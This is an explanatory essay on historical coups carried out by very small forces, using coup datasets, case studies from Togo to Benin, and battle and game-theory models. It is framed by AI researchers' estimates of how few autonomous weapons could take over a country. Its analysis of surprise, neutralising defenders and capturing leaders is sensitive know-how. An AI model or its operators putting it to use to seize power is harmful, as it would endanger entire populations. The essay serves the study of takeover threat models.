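# How small a force can seize a state: historical seizures of power and claims about autonomous weapons

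## What counts as seizing a state, and whose numbers are counted

A coup d'état is an illegal, overt attempt by a group, usually from within the state or its armed forces, to remove the government. Coup-makers often command only a fraction of their country's army, and some governments have fallen to a few dozen people. Political scientists study these cases to explain why governments fall. Some AI researchers now cite them to estimate how few autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action) could take over a country. One of these researchers, Tom Davidson, suggested in 2025 that 10,000 drones might be enough.

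Accounts of coups are often vague about what counts as taking over a country, and about whether the number of people they give includes only those who planned the coup or everybody who carried it out. Both points affect what a coup by a few dozen people in one country shows about the force needed elsewhere.

### Coups and the events that resemble them

Much of the later research relies on a definition from the political scientists Powell and Thyne, in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). Under this definition, a coup must target the chief executive, and the people attempting it must belong to the state, whether as soldiers, security officers or civilian members of the government. The attempt must be illegal and overt, meaning that someone makes a visible move to take power, so a plot that the police break up beforehand does not count. It does not have to cause any deaths.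 A revolt by Nepalese police against their officers over poor food rations was a mutiny rather than a coup, because the police never challenged the prime minister.

An assassination removes a leader without a wider attempt to take over the government. Powell and Thyne count the killing of King Faisal II of Iraq in 1958 as part of a coup, since the killers belonged to a conspiracy inside the state. They leave out the killing of Rwanda's President Habyarimana in 1994, which they attribute to people outside the government. A revolution draws on large numbers of people who hold no post in the state. In an invasion, the force that overthrows the government is mainly foreign, as when Tanzania's army drove Idi Amin out of Uganda in 1979. Foreign help alone does not turn a coup into an invasion. The CIA backed the Iranian coup of 1953, but Iranians overthrew Prime Minister Mosaddeq. In an executive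 coup, or self-coup, the person who seizes unlawful power already heads the government, so the leader stays in office.

Many cases depend on these boundaries. After a first round of merging 14 earlier lists, Powell and Thyne had 1,259 alleged coups to check one by one. They rejected 809, including 153 episodes of rebel fighting, 52 executive coups, 43 popular protests, 25 assassination attempts and 18 efforts by foreign governments or mercenaries.

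The people who remain in the record are therefore insiders. They were already soldiers or officeholders, and other soldiers knew them and might take their orders. Powell and Thyne deliberately excluded attempts by forces from outside the state, so their success rates may not apply to such forces at all. Anyone who uses those rates for an outside force, human or mechanical, needs a separate argument for doing so.

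### When an attempt has succeeded

Powell and Thyne call a coup successful if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days. By this test the Soviet coup of August 1991 failed, because its leaders deposed President Gorbachev for only three days. Powell and Thyne admit that a week is "somewhat arbitrary". They rejected the political scientist Rosemary O'Kane's rule, under which a coup succeeds when the plotters install a government of their own choosing, because it requires knowing what the plotters wanted. For example, it is hard to say whether the officers who took power in Mauritania in 2005 succeeded under O'Kane's rule, because they went on to hold elections and barred members of the military from standing.

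Other studies require a longer hold on power. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) requires ten days, partly to allow time for foreign governments to react. *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook* (Marshall and Marshall, 2016) requires a month.

All of these tests measure time in power, not how much of the country obeys. Removing the leader, controlling the capital and governing the country are separate achievements. The Soviet plotters removed the leader for three days. Houthi fighters in Yemen went further in January 2015, when they attacked loyalist forces in the capital and forced the government to resign. Marshall and Marshall describe the result as a collapse of central authority, and they class the episode as a rebel victory rather than a coup. In Sierra Leone, Major Johnny Paul Koroma overthrew the elected president in May 1997 and ruled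 until Nigerian troops captured Freetown the following February. He held power months longer than any of the tests above requires, but the president he had overthrown returned to office.

Announcing a coup on television achieves less than any of these. AFP's *Africa coups* (2025) reports that in December 2025 soldiers in Benin declared they had ousted President Patrice Talon, while his entourage said he was safe and the army was regaining control.

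The force needed to remove a leader, control a capital or govern a country can differ enormously. A handful of people can kill or capture a leader. To control a capital, they need either enough troops to occupy it or the tolerance of the troops already there. To govern, they need tax offices, courts and provincial garrisons to keep working for them for years. Consolidation is the period in which new rulers secure that lasting obedience, and a headcount from the first morning provides very little information about it.

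### Four ways to count the same force

Suppose a country has 12,000 soldiers and police. Twenty officers plot against the president. One morning they lead a force of 200, themselves included, into the presidential palace and arrest the president. Over the day other units declare their support for the plotters, and by nightfall 2,000 people are on their side. The remaining 10,000 stay in their barracks and stations, and nobody fights for the president.

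| Group | Number | Share of all soldiers and police |
|---|---|---|
| Conspirators, who planned the coup | 20 | 1 in 600 |
| Seizing force, which carried it out in the first hours | 200 | 1 in 60 |
| Everyone who had joined by nightfall | 2,000 | 1 in 6 |
| Bystander forces, which neither joined nor fought | 10,000 | 5 in 6 |

One newspaper could report that 20 officers had overthrown the president, another that 200 people had, and a third that 2,000 troops had, and all three would be right if they were counting different groups. A reader who compared the first report with an account of another coup "by 2,000 soldiers" might conclude that the second government was a hundred times harder to topple, even though the two coups could have been identical.

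The 200 people in the seizing force are the relevant count for how small a force can be, but that count means little without the 10,000 bystanders. If only a tenth of the bystanders had marched on the palace, the seizing force would have faced five times its own strength. News reports seldom give the number of people who did nothing, so the figure most needed to understand how 200 were enough is usually the hardest to find.

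On 29 August 2026, soldiers fought forces loyal to Niger's ruling junta for several hours across the capital, Niamey. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) describes the fighting as an apparent attempt to seize power. State media put the attackers at "hundreds of disaffected soldiers", according to The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026). "Hundreds" could mean 200 or 900, and it could cover only the soldiers who opened the attack or also any who joined once the shooting had started. The number also came from the government under attack, and governments have reasons to overstate or understate a threat. Powell and Thyne don't count unexecuted plots, partly because rulers invent or inflate them to justify repression.

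### How often coups succeed

Powell and Thyne found 457 coup attempts in 94 states between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. The success rate varied only modestly among the regions with many coups, from 45.8% in the Middle East to 55.9% in Asia. Europe had just 12 attempts, four of them successful, so the record contains little direct evidence about states like those in Europe.

Attempts became rarer after the 1960s but never stopped. By the end of 2023, Powell and Thyne's updated list held 491 attempts and 245 successes, again almost half. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) counts more than 490 attempts since 1950. The latest additions come mostly from Africa, where AFP counted ten successful coups in the five years to December 2025. DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) reported that soldiers took power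 in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau and failed to do so in Benin, all within eight weeks. On the day of the fighting in Niamey, Powell and Thyne tentatively added Niger to their online data and warned of "substantial revisions", so any total for 2026 is provisional.

Other lists give somewhat different results. Albrecht and colleagues compared several of them, including three that cover the same years, 1950 to 2017:

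| Dataset | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | Time in power required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 475 | 235 | 49% | 7 days |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 477 | 229 | 48% | 10 days |
| Marshall and Marshall | 530 | 210 | 40% | 1 month |

The first two totals are almost the same, but Albrecht and colleagues dropped 34 of Powell and Thyne's cases and added 37 others. Marshall and Marshall's success rate is lower partly because their test is stricter, but even with 235 successes instead of 210, it would be only 44%. The rest of the gap comes from their longer list of failures.

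The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois has the largest count, with 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026. That is more than twice Powell and Thyne's figure, mainly because the Cline Center counts more kinds of event. Its total includes 281 conspiracies that never became attempts, as well as executive coups and popular revolts, both of which Powell and Thyne exclude. Of the 1,161 events, 472 succeeded, or 41%. Excluding the conspiracies leaves 880 events and raises the success rate to 54%.

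The Cline total has also grown quickly, mostly because of changes in record-keeping rather than new coups. It stood at 1,000 events at the end of 2023 and has risen by 16% in little more than two years. Of the 161 events that the Cline Center has added, 66 came from a second look at events that Powell and Thyne had discarded and 47 came from Colpus, another research team's dataset, which leaves at most 48 that can be new coups.

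"About half succeed" is a fair summary of coup attempts in which insiders moved openly. It does not give the odds for a randomly chosen group of soldiers, because plotters choose when to act, and that choice helps keep the rate near one half.

### The missing headcount

None of these datasets appears to record the size of the seizing force. Powell and Thyne's final list has columns for the country, date, outcome and source of each coup. Marshall and Marshall add the leader's name and the number of deaths. *Cline Center Coup d'État Project Dataset* (Peyton, Bajjalieh, Shalmon and colleagues, 2023) lists 22 variables, including whether the deposed leader was injured, jailed or exiled, but not the size of the force. The 2026 version has 29, and the Cline Center's summary of it again mentions outcomes, the type of people who started the coup and the fate of the leader.

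Newer projects have concentrated on who leads coups. *The Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) presents Colpus, a dataset built to record the identity and goals of coup-makers. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) sorts 474 coups by whether civilians or junior, mid-ranking or senior officers led them. Albrecht and colleagues come closest to measuring force, since they planned to add the "organizational and material resources" that plotters deployed, though these might not include the number of people involved.

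The gap probably has a practical cause. The Cline Center once deleted several variables because its coders, working separately, did not agree often enough on what to enter. Coders who had to choose among 20, 200 and 2,000 for a single event would have the same problem.

Without headcounts, nobody can use these datasets to compare the success rate of forces of 50 with that of forces of 5,000. The evidence on small forces has to come from histories, memoirs and news reports of individual coups, which favour the cases that worked. If a few dozen people try to capture a president and fail, the attempt may be recorded only as a mutiny or a rumour, or not at all. Powell and Thyne rejected 171 alleged coups because they could find no evidence of them and another 167 because nobody had made an overt move. Nobody knows how many of these were small, hopeless plots.

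Suppose there are ten known cases in which fewer than 100 people toppled a government. If ten other groups of that size tried and failed, small forces succeed half the time. If 190 others failed, they succeed one time in twenty. The ten known cases are the same in both scenarios. We can conclude from them that a force of that size can be enough under some conditions, but we can't use them to estimate the odds of success or the size of force needed in another country.

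The cases can show what those conditions are, and four matter most. Size is the number of people or machines that actively carry out the takeover in its first hours. Surprise means acting before the government can learn of the attempt and organise a response. Acquiescence is the decision of officers, officials and other elites not to resist, whether or not they approve. It kept the 10,000 in their barracks in the example above. Legitimacy is the belief of soldiers, officials and the public that a ruler is entitled to their obedience. It matters more after the first day, when the new rulers must give orders to people they have no troops to watch.

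## The smallest forces that succeeded, and similar forces that failed

Between 1963 and 1980, forces of between 16 and about 70 people, by most accounts, brought down the governments of Togo, Seychelles, the Comoros, Grenada, Liberia and Suriname. Each country had fewer than two million inhabitants. Togo and Grenada had armies smaller than a normal battalion (roughly 300 to 1,000 soldiers), and Seychelles had no army.

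### Six governments that fell to a few dozen people

President Sylvanus Olympio of Togo kept the army at about 250 men, which left no room for Togolese veterans of France's colonial wars. According to Time's *Togo*, published the week after the coup, a jobless former sergeant named Emmanuel Bodjollé conspired with 30 other non-commissioned officers and acted after Olympio tore up a last plea to enlist at least 60 veterans. Shortly after midnight on 13 January 1963, soldiers broke into Olympio's house. He escaped through a window into the grounds of the American embassy next door. The soldiers found him there and shot him that morning. Other soldiers arrested several ministers, and most of the rest of the cabinet fled or hid.

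The figure of 31 is the number of conspirators, but Olympio's widow put the number of soldiers at the house at about 70, and others were making arrests elsewhere in the capital. The serving army had little reason to stop them. Skinner (2019), in *West Africa's first coup*, explains that serving soldiers also resented Olympio's limits on military spending, and within three days the new president, Nicolas Grunitzky, had promised to triple the size of the army. Many Africans at the time suspected that France or Ghana had helped the plotters, which would mean that the headcounts leave out part of the support for the coup. Skinner searched American, French and Ghanaian records and could not prove either suspicion.

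In June 1977, Seychelles had about 60,000 people and only a ceremonial unit of 120 armed police. Gregory Mattson, then the senior American diplomat there, recalls in ADST's oral history collection *Seychelles Country Reader* that the unit kept its weapons in an armoury. Before dawn on 5 June, supporters of the prime minister, France-Albert René, captured the armoury and soon held the radio station and the airport too. President James Mancham was in London. All but two of his ministers were also abroad, according to British High Commission Victoria's *Coup* (1977), a letter to London written four days later.

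Estimates of the size of the attacking force differ widely. The coup-makers claimed 200 people in their first communiqués. Country Studies' *Seychelles Coup by Rene Supporters, 1977* puts the number at 60 and states that all of them trained in Tanzania. The British diplomats reported that 30 or 40 people had trained in arms, "possibly more". Mattson remembered "a few score people with at most 20 weapons", and thought the coup's popular name, the Coup of 60 Rifles, was a massive exaggeration. JusticeInfo's *The Seychelles Truth Commission hears about the 1977 coup* (2019) reports that James Michel, who took part and later became president, told a truth commission that perhaps four people had trained in Tanzania.

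Part of the police had already changed sides. According to the British letter, the plotters had won over middle-ranking and senior officers who sympathised with René's party. A sergeant in the police special forces testified that he went out with armed coup-makers that same day to look for a supporter of Mancham, whom one of the coup-makers later shot dead. Michel counted three deaths, including a policeman who had refused to hand over the keys to the armoury. Britain, the United States and Tanzania recognised the new government on 13 June, according to the University of Central Arkansas' *Seychelles (1976-present)*.

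About two months earlier, a Kenyan emissary had warned Mancham over lunch and urged him to act against René, but Mancham declined, according to the Kenyan newspaper Nation. One of Mancham's aides had remarked that "twenty-five men with sticks" could take the country, according to Mwananchi's *When ousted Seychelles president used 680 Hotel to try and grab back*.

In the Comoros, another group of Indian Ocean islands, the attackers came from outside the state. The French mercenary Bob Denard landed on 13 May 1978 with 40 to 50 men, and they captured President Ali Soilih that night. Soilih's soldiers and youth militia put up little resistance. Denard's backers included Ahmed Abdallah, a former president whom Soilih had helped to overthrow three years earlier. Abdallah returned to power, and Soilih died in custody about two weeks after the landing. Denard remained a dominant figure in the country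 until 1989.

In Grenada, about 46 members of an opposition party, the New Jewel Movement, attacked the army's barracks before dawn on 13 March 1979, while Prime Minister Eric Gairy was abroad. The army had roughly 200 soldiers, many asleep, and it collapsed within hours. The party then used the radio station to call for support. Crowds turned out across the island, and police stations surrendered one after another during the day. Most of the people who made the coup effective joined after the only real fight was over.

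Liberia was the largest of the six, with nearly two million people and an army of perhaps 5,000 to 6,000. On 12 April 1980, 17 soldiers and non-commissioned officers under Master Sergeant Samuel Doe entered the president's mansion in Monrovia and killed President William Tolbert. The army's rank and file came mainly from indigenous groups that a small settler elite had long excluded from power, and no unit came to the government's rescue. Ten days later the new rulers executed 13 of Tolbert's officials. The ruling council that Doe set up also had 17 founding members, so the figure of 17 may include only the leaders and omit other soldiers who helped that night.

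Suriname's coup has a similar label, the "group of sixteen". On 25 February 1980, sixteen sergeants led by Dési Bouterse began a revolt in an army of several hundred, after a long dispute over the sergeants' right to form a union. Other soldiers joined them during the day. The police resisted longer than the army, and gave up after a naval vessel shelled their headquarters in the capital. A Surinamese lieutenant later said a Dutch colonel advising the army had asked him in 1979 to prepare a coup. The colonel denied it.

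| Case | Population | Seizing force | Defenders near the seat of government | Local ratio, attackers to defenders | Whole army or armed police | Ratio to the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Togo 1963 | Under 2 million | 31 to about 70 | No guards reported fighting | Attackers unopposed | About 250 | 1 to 8, up to 1 to 4 |
| Seychelles 1977 | 60,000 | 30 to 200, probably near 60 | A few police at the armoury | Attackers well ahead | 120 | 1 to 4, up to 5 to 3 |
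| Comoros 1978 | About 320,000 | 40 to 50 | Presidential guards, number uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Grenada 1979 | About 94,000 | About 46 | Up to 200 in barracks, many asleep | As low as 1 to 4 | About 200 | About 1 to 4 |
| Liberia 1980 | Nearly 2 million | 17, possibly more | Mansion guards, number uncertain | Uncertain | 5,000 to 6,000 | About 1 to 300 or 350 |
| Suriname 1980 | About 355,000 | 16 at the start | Sentries, then city police, number uncertain | Uncertain | Roughly 600 to 800 | About 1 to 40 or 50 |

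The whole-army figures leave out ordinary police and, in Togo, the gendarmerie. Those for Grenada, Liberia and Suriname are rough.

### Why the local ratio is more informative

Doe's men faced an army some 300 times their number, while René's supporters probably faced about twice their own number. Both governments fell within hours, so the ratio to the whole army can't have mattered much on the first morning. Most of Liberia's soldiers were asleep, in other towns, or waiting for orders that never came. To affect the outcome, they would have had to reach the mansion in time and be willing to fight there.

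The local ratio compares the attackers only with the armed people close enough to fight them before the takeover is complete, so it leaves those soldiers out. If 50 guards were on duty at Tolbert's mansion, the 17 attackers faced odds of about 1 to 3. If there were 100 guards, the odds were about 1 to 6. Those are bad odds, but they are 50 to 100 times better than 1 to 300, and surprise could plausibly overcome that disadvantage.

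Even the local ratio can overstate the strength of the defence. In Grenada almost the whole army was in one place, so the two ratios were about the same, and both favoured the government by roughly four to one. The attackers still won because the soldiers were asleep and didn't have time to wake up and find their weapons. In Seychelles the 120 armed police lost access to most of their weapons when the attackers captured the armoury.

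The local ratio is hard to use for prediction because a forecaster would first have to know which soldiers will fight, and that depends largely on what each of them expects the others to do. On 12 January 1963, an observer in Togo would have counted the 250 soldiers as Olympio's defenders. We leave most of them out only because we know they did not defend him.

If the first hours don't decide the outcome, the force's size relative to the whole army matters again. Soldiers who were too far away at dawn can arrive by evening, and a government that still has a leader and a working radio can call on them. Several of the attempts failed this way.

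### Similar forces that failed

Five of the six countries later faced new attempts, some by people who had taken part in the first coup. These cases are useful because they allow comparison of attempts in the same country that had different outcomes.

In Seychelles, René built the army that Mancham had lacked. Twelve Tanzanian military trainers arrived within three weeks of the coup, according to the University of Central Arkansas, and Soviet advisers followed in 1978. On 25 November 1981, a group led by the mercenary Mike Hoare flew in to restore Mancham. South Africa's truth commission, the TRC, describes the group as a mix of mercenaries and members of the South African armed forces. Hoare testified at his trial that the South African government had approved the attempt and supplied weapons, according to the press report *Trial Reveals S. Africa's Role in Seychelles Coup*.

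Hoare's force was about as large as René's had been. UNHCR's *Seychelles* counts 44 men who fled to South Africa afterwards and an advance party of eight, five of whom were arrested. Other totals go up to 53. But the attackers never left the airport area in strength. The Christian Science Monitor's *But this land of winter escape is vulnerable to coups* reports that a customs inspector noticed a gun barrel sticking out of a suitcase. After a gun battle, most of the attackers escaped on a hijacked airliner. The newspaper judged that most islanders did not want Mancham back, so Hoare might have struggled even if he had reached the capital. Some soldiers in René's new army revolted in August 1982, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Grumbling in Army ranks sparks armed revolt in the Seychelles*, but René survived and stayed in office until 2004.

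Étienne Eyadéma, the sergeant who said in 1963 that he had shot Olympio, took power in Togo in 1967. On 23 September 1986, about 70 armed dissidents, close to the number of soldiers Olympio's widow had described, crossed from Ghana into the capital and tried to overthrow him. Eyadéma lived in a military camp rather than an ordinary house like Olympio's, and the attackers had to fight the soldiers there. Seven people died and the authorities captured 19. France, which had not rescued Olympio, supported Eyadéma.

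In Liberia, Thomas Quiwonkpa, one of the leaders of the 1980 coup, returned from exile in November 1985 to overthrow Doe. Some accounts put his force at about two dozen heavily armed men and others at 500 to 600, perhaps because the larger figures include people who joined after he arrived. Doe survived the first hours and announced on the air that he was still in charge. Soldiers from Doe's ethnic group, the Krahn, stayed loyal and captured and killed Quiwonkpa three days after the attempt began. In Suriname, Wilfred Hawker, one of the original sixteen sergeants, turned against Bouterse in March 1981, but one of his trusted men leaked the plan to military intelligence. Hawker tried again a year later, and Bouterse's government executed him.

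The Comoros provide the closest comparison, since the same man led both attempts. Denard landed again on 28 September 1995, this time with 33 mercenaries, and deposed the president. His side soon grew to about 300, including presidential guards, many of whom he had once commanded. The landing worked as well against the Comorian government as the one in 1978. France had let him stay in 1978, but this time some 600 French troops arrived and arrested him within about a week. Whether his coup passes Powell and Thyne's seven-day test depends on the hour from which the days are counted, but he did not keep the country.

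Foreign troops also decided the outcome in the Maldives, where about 200,000 people lived in 1988. On 3 November, roughly 80 Tamil fighters from Sri Lanka, working with a Maldivian businessman, landed in the capital, Malé, before dawn. They overran much of the city but failed to capture President Maumoon Abdul Gayoom or the headquarters of the security forces. Gayoom went into hiding and appealed to other countries for help. Indian paratroopers landed that night. The attackers fled by sea with hostages, and the Indian navy caught them.

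The Democratic Republic of the Congo has more than 100 million people and an army of well over 100,000. On 19 May 2024, about 50 men led by Christian Malanga, an exiled politician, attacked the home of a senior politician in Kinshasa and then entered the building that houses the president's offices. They filmed themselves replacing the national flag. President Félix Tshisekedi was not in the building, no army unit joined the attackers, and security forces killed Malanga and arrested most of his men within hours. The group briefly held one of the most important buildings in the country but gained no control over anyone outside it.

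In December 2025, soldiers in Benin announced on television that they had removed President Patrice Talon. Unlike Malanga's men, they were insiders. About eight appeared on screen, and the government announced 14 arrests that day, but the full size of the group is unclear. They attacked Talon's residence but did not capture him, and his guards and much of the army stayed loyal. Nigeria sent fighter jets and ground troops at Benin's request, and France provided surveillance and logistical support. Loyal soldiers had already begun to regain control, so Talon might have stayed in power without foreign help, but the air strikes made it much harder for the remaining mutineers to hold out and win over other units.

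The fighting in Niamey in August 2026 doesn't belong in this group because the reported number of attackers is too vague to compare with the numbers above.

### What differed

The number of attackers explains little of the difference between success and failure. Hoare's force was about the size of Denard's first one, and the force that attacked the Maldives was larger than most of those that succeeded. Surprise did not guarantee success either. Hoare and Hawker lost it, but the attackers in Malé and Kinshasa achieved it and still failed.

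Whether the leader was in the country had no consistent effect on the outcome, but in all the successful seizures he was unable to direct a response. Mancham and Gairy were abroad, and nobody left behind had equal authority to organise a defence. Olympio, Soilih and Tolbert were in the country, and the attackers captured or killed all three. Gayoom, Doe in 1985 and Talon were also in the country, but they avoided capture and could give orders or ask for help, and the attempts against them failed.

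A government also needs a force willing to defend it. In the successful seizures, Tolbert's army did nothing to restore his government, and parts of the Seychelles police worked with the plotters. In the failures, a loyal force was available: police and soldiers at the airport in Seychelles, Eyadéma's camp, the Krahn soldiers, the security headquarters in Malé, or the guards in Kinshasa and Benin. Foreign troops filled this role in the Comoros in 1995, and in the Maldives they rescued a government whose own forces had held out but could not expel the attackers. The attempts in Liberia in 1985 and Congo in 2024 failed without foreign intervention.

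Saying that a government fell because nobody defended it in time is partly circular, since it nearly repeats that the government fell. The explanation becomes useful when there was evidence beforehand about who would fight. In Togo there was some evidence, because the soldiers and the veterans visibly shared a grievance. In the Comoros, the French government made the crucial decision in both 1978 and 1995, and counting Comorian soldiers would not have revealed what it would decide.

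Outside forces had less to offer the army they were attacking. But the mercenaries in these cases all relied on a local politician whom officials could begin to obey, rather than coming to rule by themselves. Denard brought back Abdallah, Hoare intended to bring back Mancham, and the fighters in Malé had a Maldivian sponsor.

### What cases chosen by outcome can support

Togo, Seychelles, the Comoros, Grenada, Liberia and Suriname appear in discussions of small coups because small forces won there, so these cases alone can't give the odds of success. Adding failures improves the comparison but still doesn't produce a probability. Excluding Hawker's attempts, which lack a headcount, there are six successes and seven failures, a success rate of 46%. That happens to be close to the rate for coups of all sizes in Africa, where *Path Dependence Through Structural Constraints* (Balaji 2025) cites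 220 attempts since 1950, 109 of them successful.

The agreement is an accident, because the seven failures were also selected, for being dramatic, recent, or in a country that had already had a successful coup. To estimate a probability, a researcher would have to choose cases by a rule that ignores the outcome, such as including every armed move against a government by fewer than 100 people in a given region and period.

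Even a complete list would have a second bias, because people with 50 men tend to attack governments that they think 50 men can overthrow. From a high success rate in island states with a few hundred soldiers, we could infer little about how the same force would do in a country with several divisions. The Congolese attempt, one of the few cases here of a tiny force attacking a very large state, failed within hours, but one case can't establish a success rate.

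Selected cases can still refute a general claim. Liberia shows that a group can overthrow a government without first outnumbering its army, and Seychelles in 1981 shows that 50 armed people are not always enough to take a small country. The six successes support only the narrower conclusion that a few dozen people have been enough in small or weakly defended states, when the leader could not respond and neither the army nor a foreign power stepped in. None of them involved so small a force taking a large state with a loyal army.

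## What the size of the force contributes

In 1963 a few dozen soldiers overthrew the president of Togo. In June 2023 several thousand Russian mercenaries marched towards Moscow and did not take power. This contrast is surprising if a takeover is a battle, which the sizes of the opposing forces should largely decide. It is less surprising if a takeover is a contest over whom officers and officials will back, because a small group can then win as long as the right people join it or stay out of its way.

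### The takeover as a battle

The best-known mathematical treatment of battle comes from an English engineer, F. W. Lanchester, in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). Suppose A attackers fight D defenders. Each attacker disables M defenders per minute, and each defender disables N attackers per minute. Then:

- attackers lost per minute = N × D
- defenders lost per minute = M × A

So M × A² − N × D² stays constant during the battle. If it is positive at the start, some attackers will remain when the last defender falls. This is Lanchester's square law, under which a force's strength equals each fighter's effectiveness multiplied by the square of the number of fighters.

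In the earlier example of a country with 12,000 soldiers and police, suppose that 2,000 of them fight back against the seizing force of 200. If each defender has an effectiveness of 1, the defenders' strength is 2,000², or 4,000,000. The attackers' strength is 200², or 40,000, multiplied by the effectiveness of each attacker. To match the defenders, who outnumber them ten to one, the attackers must each be 100 times as effective.

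The requirement is so steep because a smaller force has fewer people shooting, and each of them draws more fire. Lanchester illustrated this with machine-gunners who could each do as much damage as 16 riflemen in the same time. Under his law, matching a battalion of 1,000 riflemen takes 250 of these gunners, not the 63 or so that dividing 1,000 by 16 would suggest. Each gunner draws the fire that the riflemen would otherwise spread over four men, so he lasts a quarter as long and does only as much damage as four riflemen.

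Lanchester stated that his result assumes both sides fight in the open, everyone can aim at individual enemies, the numbers are large enough for averages to hold, and neither side runs away. If soldiers fire into an area without seeing their targets, strength grows only in proportion to numbers, and the 200 attackers would need a tenfold advantage. The effect is similar in a gateway or corridor, where only a few people on each side can fight at once.

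Coups seldom meet these conditions. The defenders may be asleep, as in Grenada, or unable to reach their weapons, as in Seychelles. They may also arrive in small groups, which Lanchester showed greatly weakens a force. An army of 50,000 is an even match for armies of 40,000 and 30,000 that fight it one after the other, but if those two join up first, they are nearly twice as strong as it is. Likewise, if the 2,000 defenders arrive in ten groups of 200, one after another, the attackers need only a tenfold advantage.

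The equations also don't account for soldiers who decline to fight. If we use the figure of 17 attackers for Liberia and count the whole army of 5,000 to 6,000 as defenders, the equations imply that each attacker was worth roughly 100,000 Liberian soldiers, which is absurd.

The square law has a mixed record even in real battles. Horwood, MacKay and Price, writing in the Royal Air Force's *Air Power Review*, examined data from several air campaigns and found that air combat does not follow it, although Lanchester had expected it to because each gunner aims at a particular aircraft. The hundredfold figure illustrates how large a disadvantage a smaller force can face in open battle and is not a measured requirement.

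### Luttwak's small active share

The strategist Edward Luttwak argued in *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* (1968) that plotters do not need most of the armed forces on their side. In his account, they need a small but critical part of the state to act for them against the people at the top, and they need to keep the rest from intervening before the outcome is clear.

The square law gives a rough idea of how much neutralisation helps the seizing force. The table keeps that force at 200 and varies how many of the 10,000 bystanders fight for the government.

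| Bystanders who fight | Odds against the attackers | Advantage each attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 to 1 | 2,500 times |
| 2,000 | 10 to 1 | 100 times |
| 1,000 | 5 to 1 | 25 times |
| 200 | Even | None |

If 98% of the bystanders stay out of the fight, the attackers benefit as much as if each of them had become 2,500 times more effective. Differences in training between soldiers of the same army have a far smaller effect. So even if a coup is treated purely as a battle, the number of people who will fight for the government matters more than how good the attackers are.

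This theory doesn't specify how small the active share can be or why the others stay out. A reviewer in War on the Rocks associates Luttwak with the view of coups as battles, in which the side with better secrecy, speed and tactical skill tends to win. On that view, other units stay out because the plotters prevent them from intervening. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, whose book the reviewer was discussing, thinks instead that soldiers tend to choose the side they expect others to support. The cases offer some support for both explanations. The attackers in Seychelles prevented a response by capturing the police armoury, but 17 men could not have physically prevented 5,000 Liberian soldiers from intervening.

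### Capozza's model of the elite's choice

*When Coups Win*, a working paper in game theory by Francesco Capozza (2026), treats a coup as a coordination problem among the elite. The important quantity in the model is pivotal weight, roughly how much a person's choice of side affects who wins. Weight comes from arms, command and proximity. A colonel with an armoured battalion in the capital has all three. A general with a larger force on a remote border lacks proximity, and an unarmed crowd outside the president's office has proximity but no arms or command.

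Extra numbers have "zero marginal product" in Capozza's model, meaning that adding people does not improve the plotters' chances if arms, command and proximity stay the same. Capozza writes that "a mass mob is not a small coup". The claim does not cover a hundred more soldiers with rifles, because they add arms as well as people. It follows from Capozza's definition of weight, not from data. A theorist who thought that crowds mattered would include numbers in the definition and get a different result.

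In the model, a small core can also grow quickly. The winners of a coup often purge the losers, so undecided officers risk ending up on the wrong side. Capozza concludes that they will try to join early instead of letting others take the risks. A plotter with a reputation for savagery can gain supporters this way, unless officers fear the future junta so much that they see no benefit in joining it.

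Capozza's other main argument concerns timing. Suppose that, compared with doing nothing, the plotters would gain B if they succeeded and lose C if they failed. If their chance of success is p, acting is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when p is greater than C / (B + C). This threshold is one half if the gain and the loss are equal, and three quarters if the loss is three times the gain. Plotters who watch and wait will act soon after their chances pass the threshold, so the share of attempts that succeed should be close to it.

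In a fragile state, plotters' chances of success might reach 50% ten times in fifty years, and in a stable state only once. If plotters act each time, the fragile state will have ten attempts and about five successes, while the stable state will have one attempt. The expected success rate is 50% in both, although the stable government is far harder to overthrow. On days when nobody tries, the chance of success may be close to zero in either country.

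If plotters are patient and judge their chances well, a threshold must exist, but placing it at one half also requires assuming that they value power about as much as they fear punishment. The main reason to believe that they do is the success rate that Capozza wants to explain. Independent measurements of plotters' risks and rewards would be much stronger evidence if they also put the threshold near one half.

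### What the data add

Capozza cites three patterns to support his timing argument. The success rate is near one half, barely changes as attempts become rarer, and is highest for the actors with the least firepower. The argument could explain these patterns, but none of them tests whether weight comes from arms, command and proximity.

*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) independently supports the first two. It uses the Cline Center's records for about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021 and counts 839 country-years with coup activity, of which 376 (45%) had a successful coup. The success rate was fairly stable over time. However, the paper describes the fall in coup activity as modest, whereas Capozza writes of attempt rates that "collapse".

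Baker and colleagues had no headcounts, so they used the Cline Center's descriptions of each coup as a rough substitute for its size. They treated conspiracies as weak attacks and coups with popular participation as strong ones:

| Type of attack | Country-years | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (conspiracy) | 198 | 0 | 0% |
| Neither | 559 | 305 | 55% |
| Strong (popular) | 82 | 71 | 87% |

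The zero that appears to directly contradict Capozza's claim about numbers is probably an artefact, because the conspiracies in the Cline Center's data never became attempts. Excluding them raises the overall success rate from 45% to 59%, so how close the rate is to one half depends partly on whether conspiracies are counted.

The 71 successes out of 82 are harder to explain away. Crowds may have helped, for example by making soldiers reluctant to shoot. But people may also have come out because the coup was already succeeding, as in Grenada, where crowds appeared after the army had collapsed. Or plotters with few weapons may expect harsher consequences if they fail and so wait for a better moment, which would also fit Capozza's third pattern. It is impossible to tell which explanation is right from a label that records only whether a coup was popular.

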